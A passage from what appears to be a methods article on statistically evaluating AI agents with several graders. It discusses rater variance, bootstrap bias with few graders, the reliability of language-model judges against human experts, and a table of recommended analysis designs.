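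With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the analysis kept track of raters across conversations and 0.019 when it drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores that the same person judged many conversations. In a second dataset, groups of raters each judged batches of 20 social media comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

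Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item, but the best number of raters per item depended on the measure. With 1,000 ratings, the average error in matching the raters' distribution of opinions was lowest when 100 raters judged each of only ten conversations. Accuracy on the social media comments was highest with one rater per comment.

The recommendation probably doesn't apply to comparisons between agents. In the simulation, the weaker model had random changes on every kind of item, so hardly any items favoured one model over the other and a few items were enough. Real agents have different strengths, and the results of their runs depend partly on luck. In the earlier example of use B, doubling the tasks helped more than doubling the graders.

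Bootstrapping also understates the differences between graders when there are few of them. Redrawing r graders with replacement gives, on average, (r − 1) / r of the correct variance for the grader effect, so the estimate is 25% too low with four graders and 5% too low with 20 (own arithmetic). This is one reason the bootstrap interval in the small study was narrower than the radiology interval.

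### Language models as extra readers

A language model can grade every episode under every condition, so a fully crossed grid is easy to collect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays several times each, in more than 110,000 calls. On essays for Brazil's national exam, the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. On English essays, the gap between models was 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between two trained people.

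Much of that strictness cancels out if the same models grade both agents, but not if a model changes between the two rounds of grading. The versions differed in strictness in all five pairs that Sunkavalli compared, by up to 133 points. An evaluator should therefore grade both agents with the same model versions at the same time. Repeating the calls to a model made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

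Sunkavalli's 12 models also can't be treated as 12 independent experts, because six were versions of Claude and the others came from three more companies. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 12 would be only as precise as the average of about 1.8 independent judges (own arithmetic). It is hard to say what population they represent, but it certainly isn't human experts. The fixed-readers analysis that Hillis and Schartz describe fits better, because its conclusion covers only the models in the study.

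Combining human and model scores can raise reliability without improving accuracy. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two human raters and seven models scored 120 essays by learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall than the model scores, and combining the two improved reliability. But reliability measures consistency, and seven models that all score the same kind of essay too low would still be consistent with one another.

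Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested model readers on agents' work. In their benchmark, agents analyse industrial data and must stop or change course when a check shows that the data can't support the next step. Three certified experts independently reviewed 60 of the agents' decisions, along with the reports. Among other things, they judged whether each report relied on invalid evidence. In 40 of the 60, the agent should have stopped or changed course. Three language models then answered the same questionnaire without seeing which agent had done the work.

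| Reader | Agreement with the expert majority, all 60 | Kappa | Reports judged to rely on invalid evidence, of the 40 | Sensitivity / specificity on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | – | – | 45% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 0.53 | 72% | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 0.60 | 52% | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.26 | 30% | 0.39 / 0.77 |

An evaluator who relied on one model would have reported a failure rate between 30% and 72%, depending on the model. DeepSeek's rate was close to the experts' 45%, but its sensitivity was estimated from only 18 reports, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 96% (own calculation).

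The three models agreed with each other on 34 of the 60, and the experts agreed with them on 30 of those (88%). All three models were therefore wrong together on four, compared with about one if their errors had been independent. The published rates also imply that a majority vote of the models would match the experts on 46 of the 60, fewer than the 48 that DeepSeek matched alone (own arithmetic). The numbers are small, and some of the shared errors may come from reports that are hard for anyone to judge, but adding models clearly did not have the effect that adding independent experts would.

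Peng and colleagues suggest accepting the models' verdicts when they are unanimous and sending the rest to experts. This would halve the experts' reading, but about one in eight of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. Peng and colleagues don't consider the models good enough to estimate the overall failure rate. In a study that compares agents, errors in the accepted verdicts matter most if they favour one agent, so experts should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts for each agent.

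### Choosing a method

Except where noted, the table is for evaluators who want their conclusions to apply to other graders and other episodes. The numbers of graders are rough guides, and the four in most rows is Hillis and Schartz's minimum.

| Outcome | Graders | Design | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC or a location-based score | 4 or more | Fully crossed | Obuchowski–Rockette with Hillis's degrees of freedom |
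| AUC | 4 or more, at least 2 per group | Groups with their own episodes | Obuchowski–Rockette for split-plot designs; Gallas's method if the groups are large |
| AUC | 2 or 3 | Fully crossed | Obuchowski–Rockette with graders fixed; the conclusion covers only them |
| Mean rating or win difference | 4 or more | Fully crossed | Crossed analysis of variance, or a mixed model with the interactions |
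| Mean rating | 4 or more | Missing or irregular gradings | Mixed model with the interactions |
| Pass or fail | 4 or more | Fully crossed, many episodes | Obuchowski–Rockette on each grader's pass rate |
| Pass or fail | 4 or more | Missing or irregular gradings | Logistic mixed model with the interactions, reported in percentage points |
| Ratings from people and language models | 4 or more people | Each grader judges every agent | Bayesian ordered regression with a random grader-by-agent term |
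| Ranking of many agents | 4 or more | Fully crossed | Generalizability theory |
| A measure with no variance formula | About 20 or more | Any, if the data identify each grader | Multi-level bootstrap that follows the design |
| Any, from language models only | Any number | Fully crossed | Models fixed, with experts checking a random sample |
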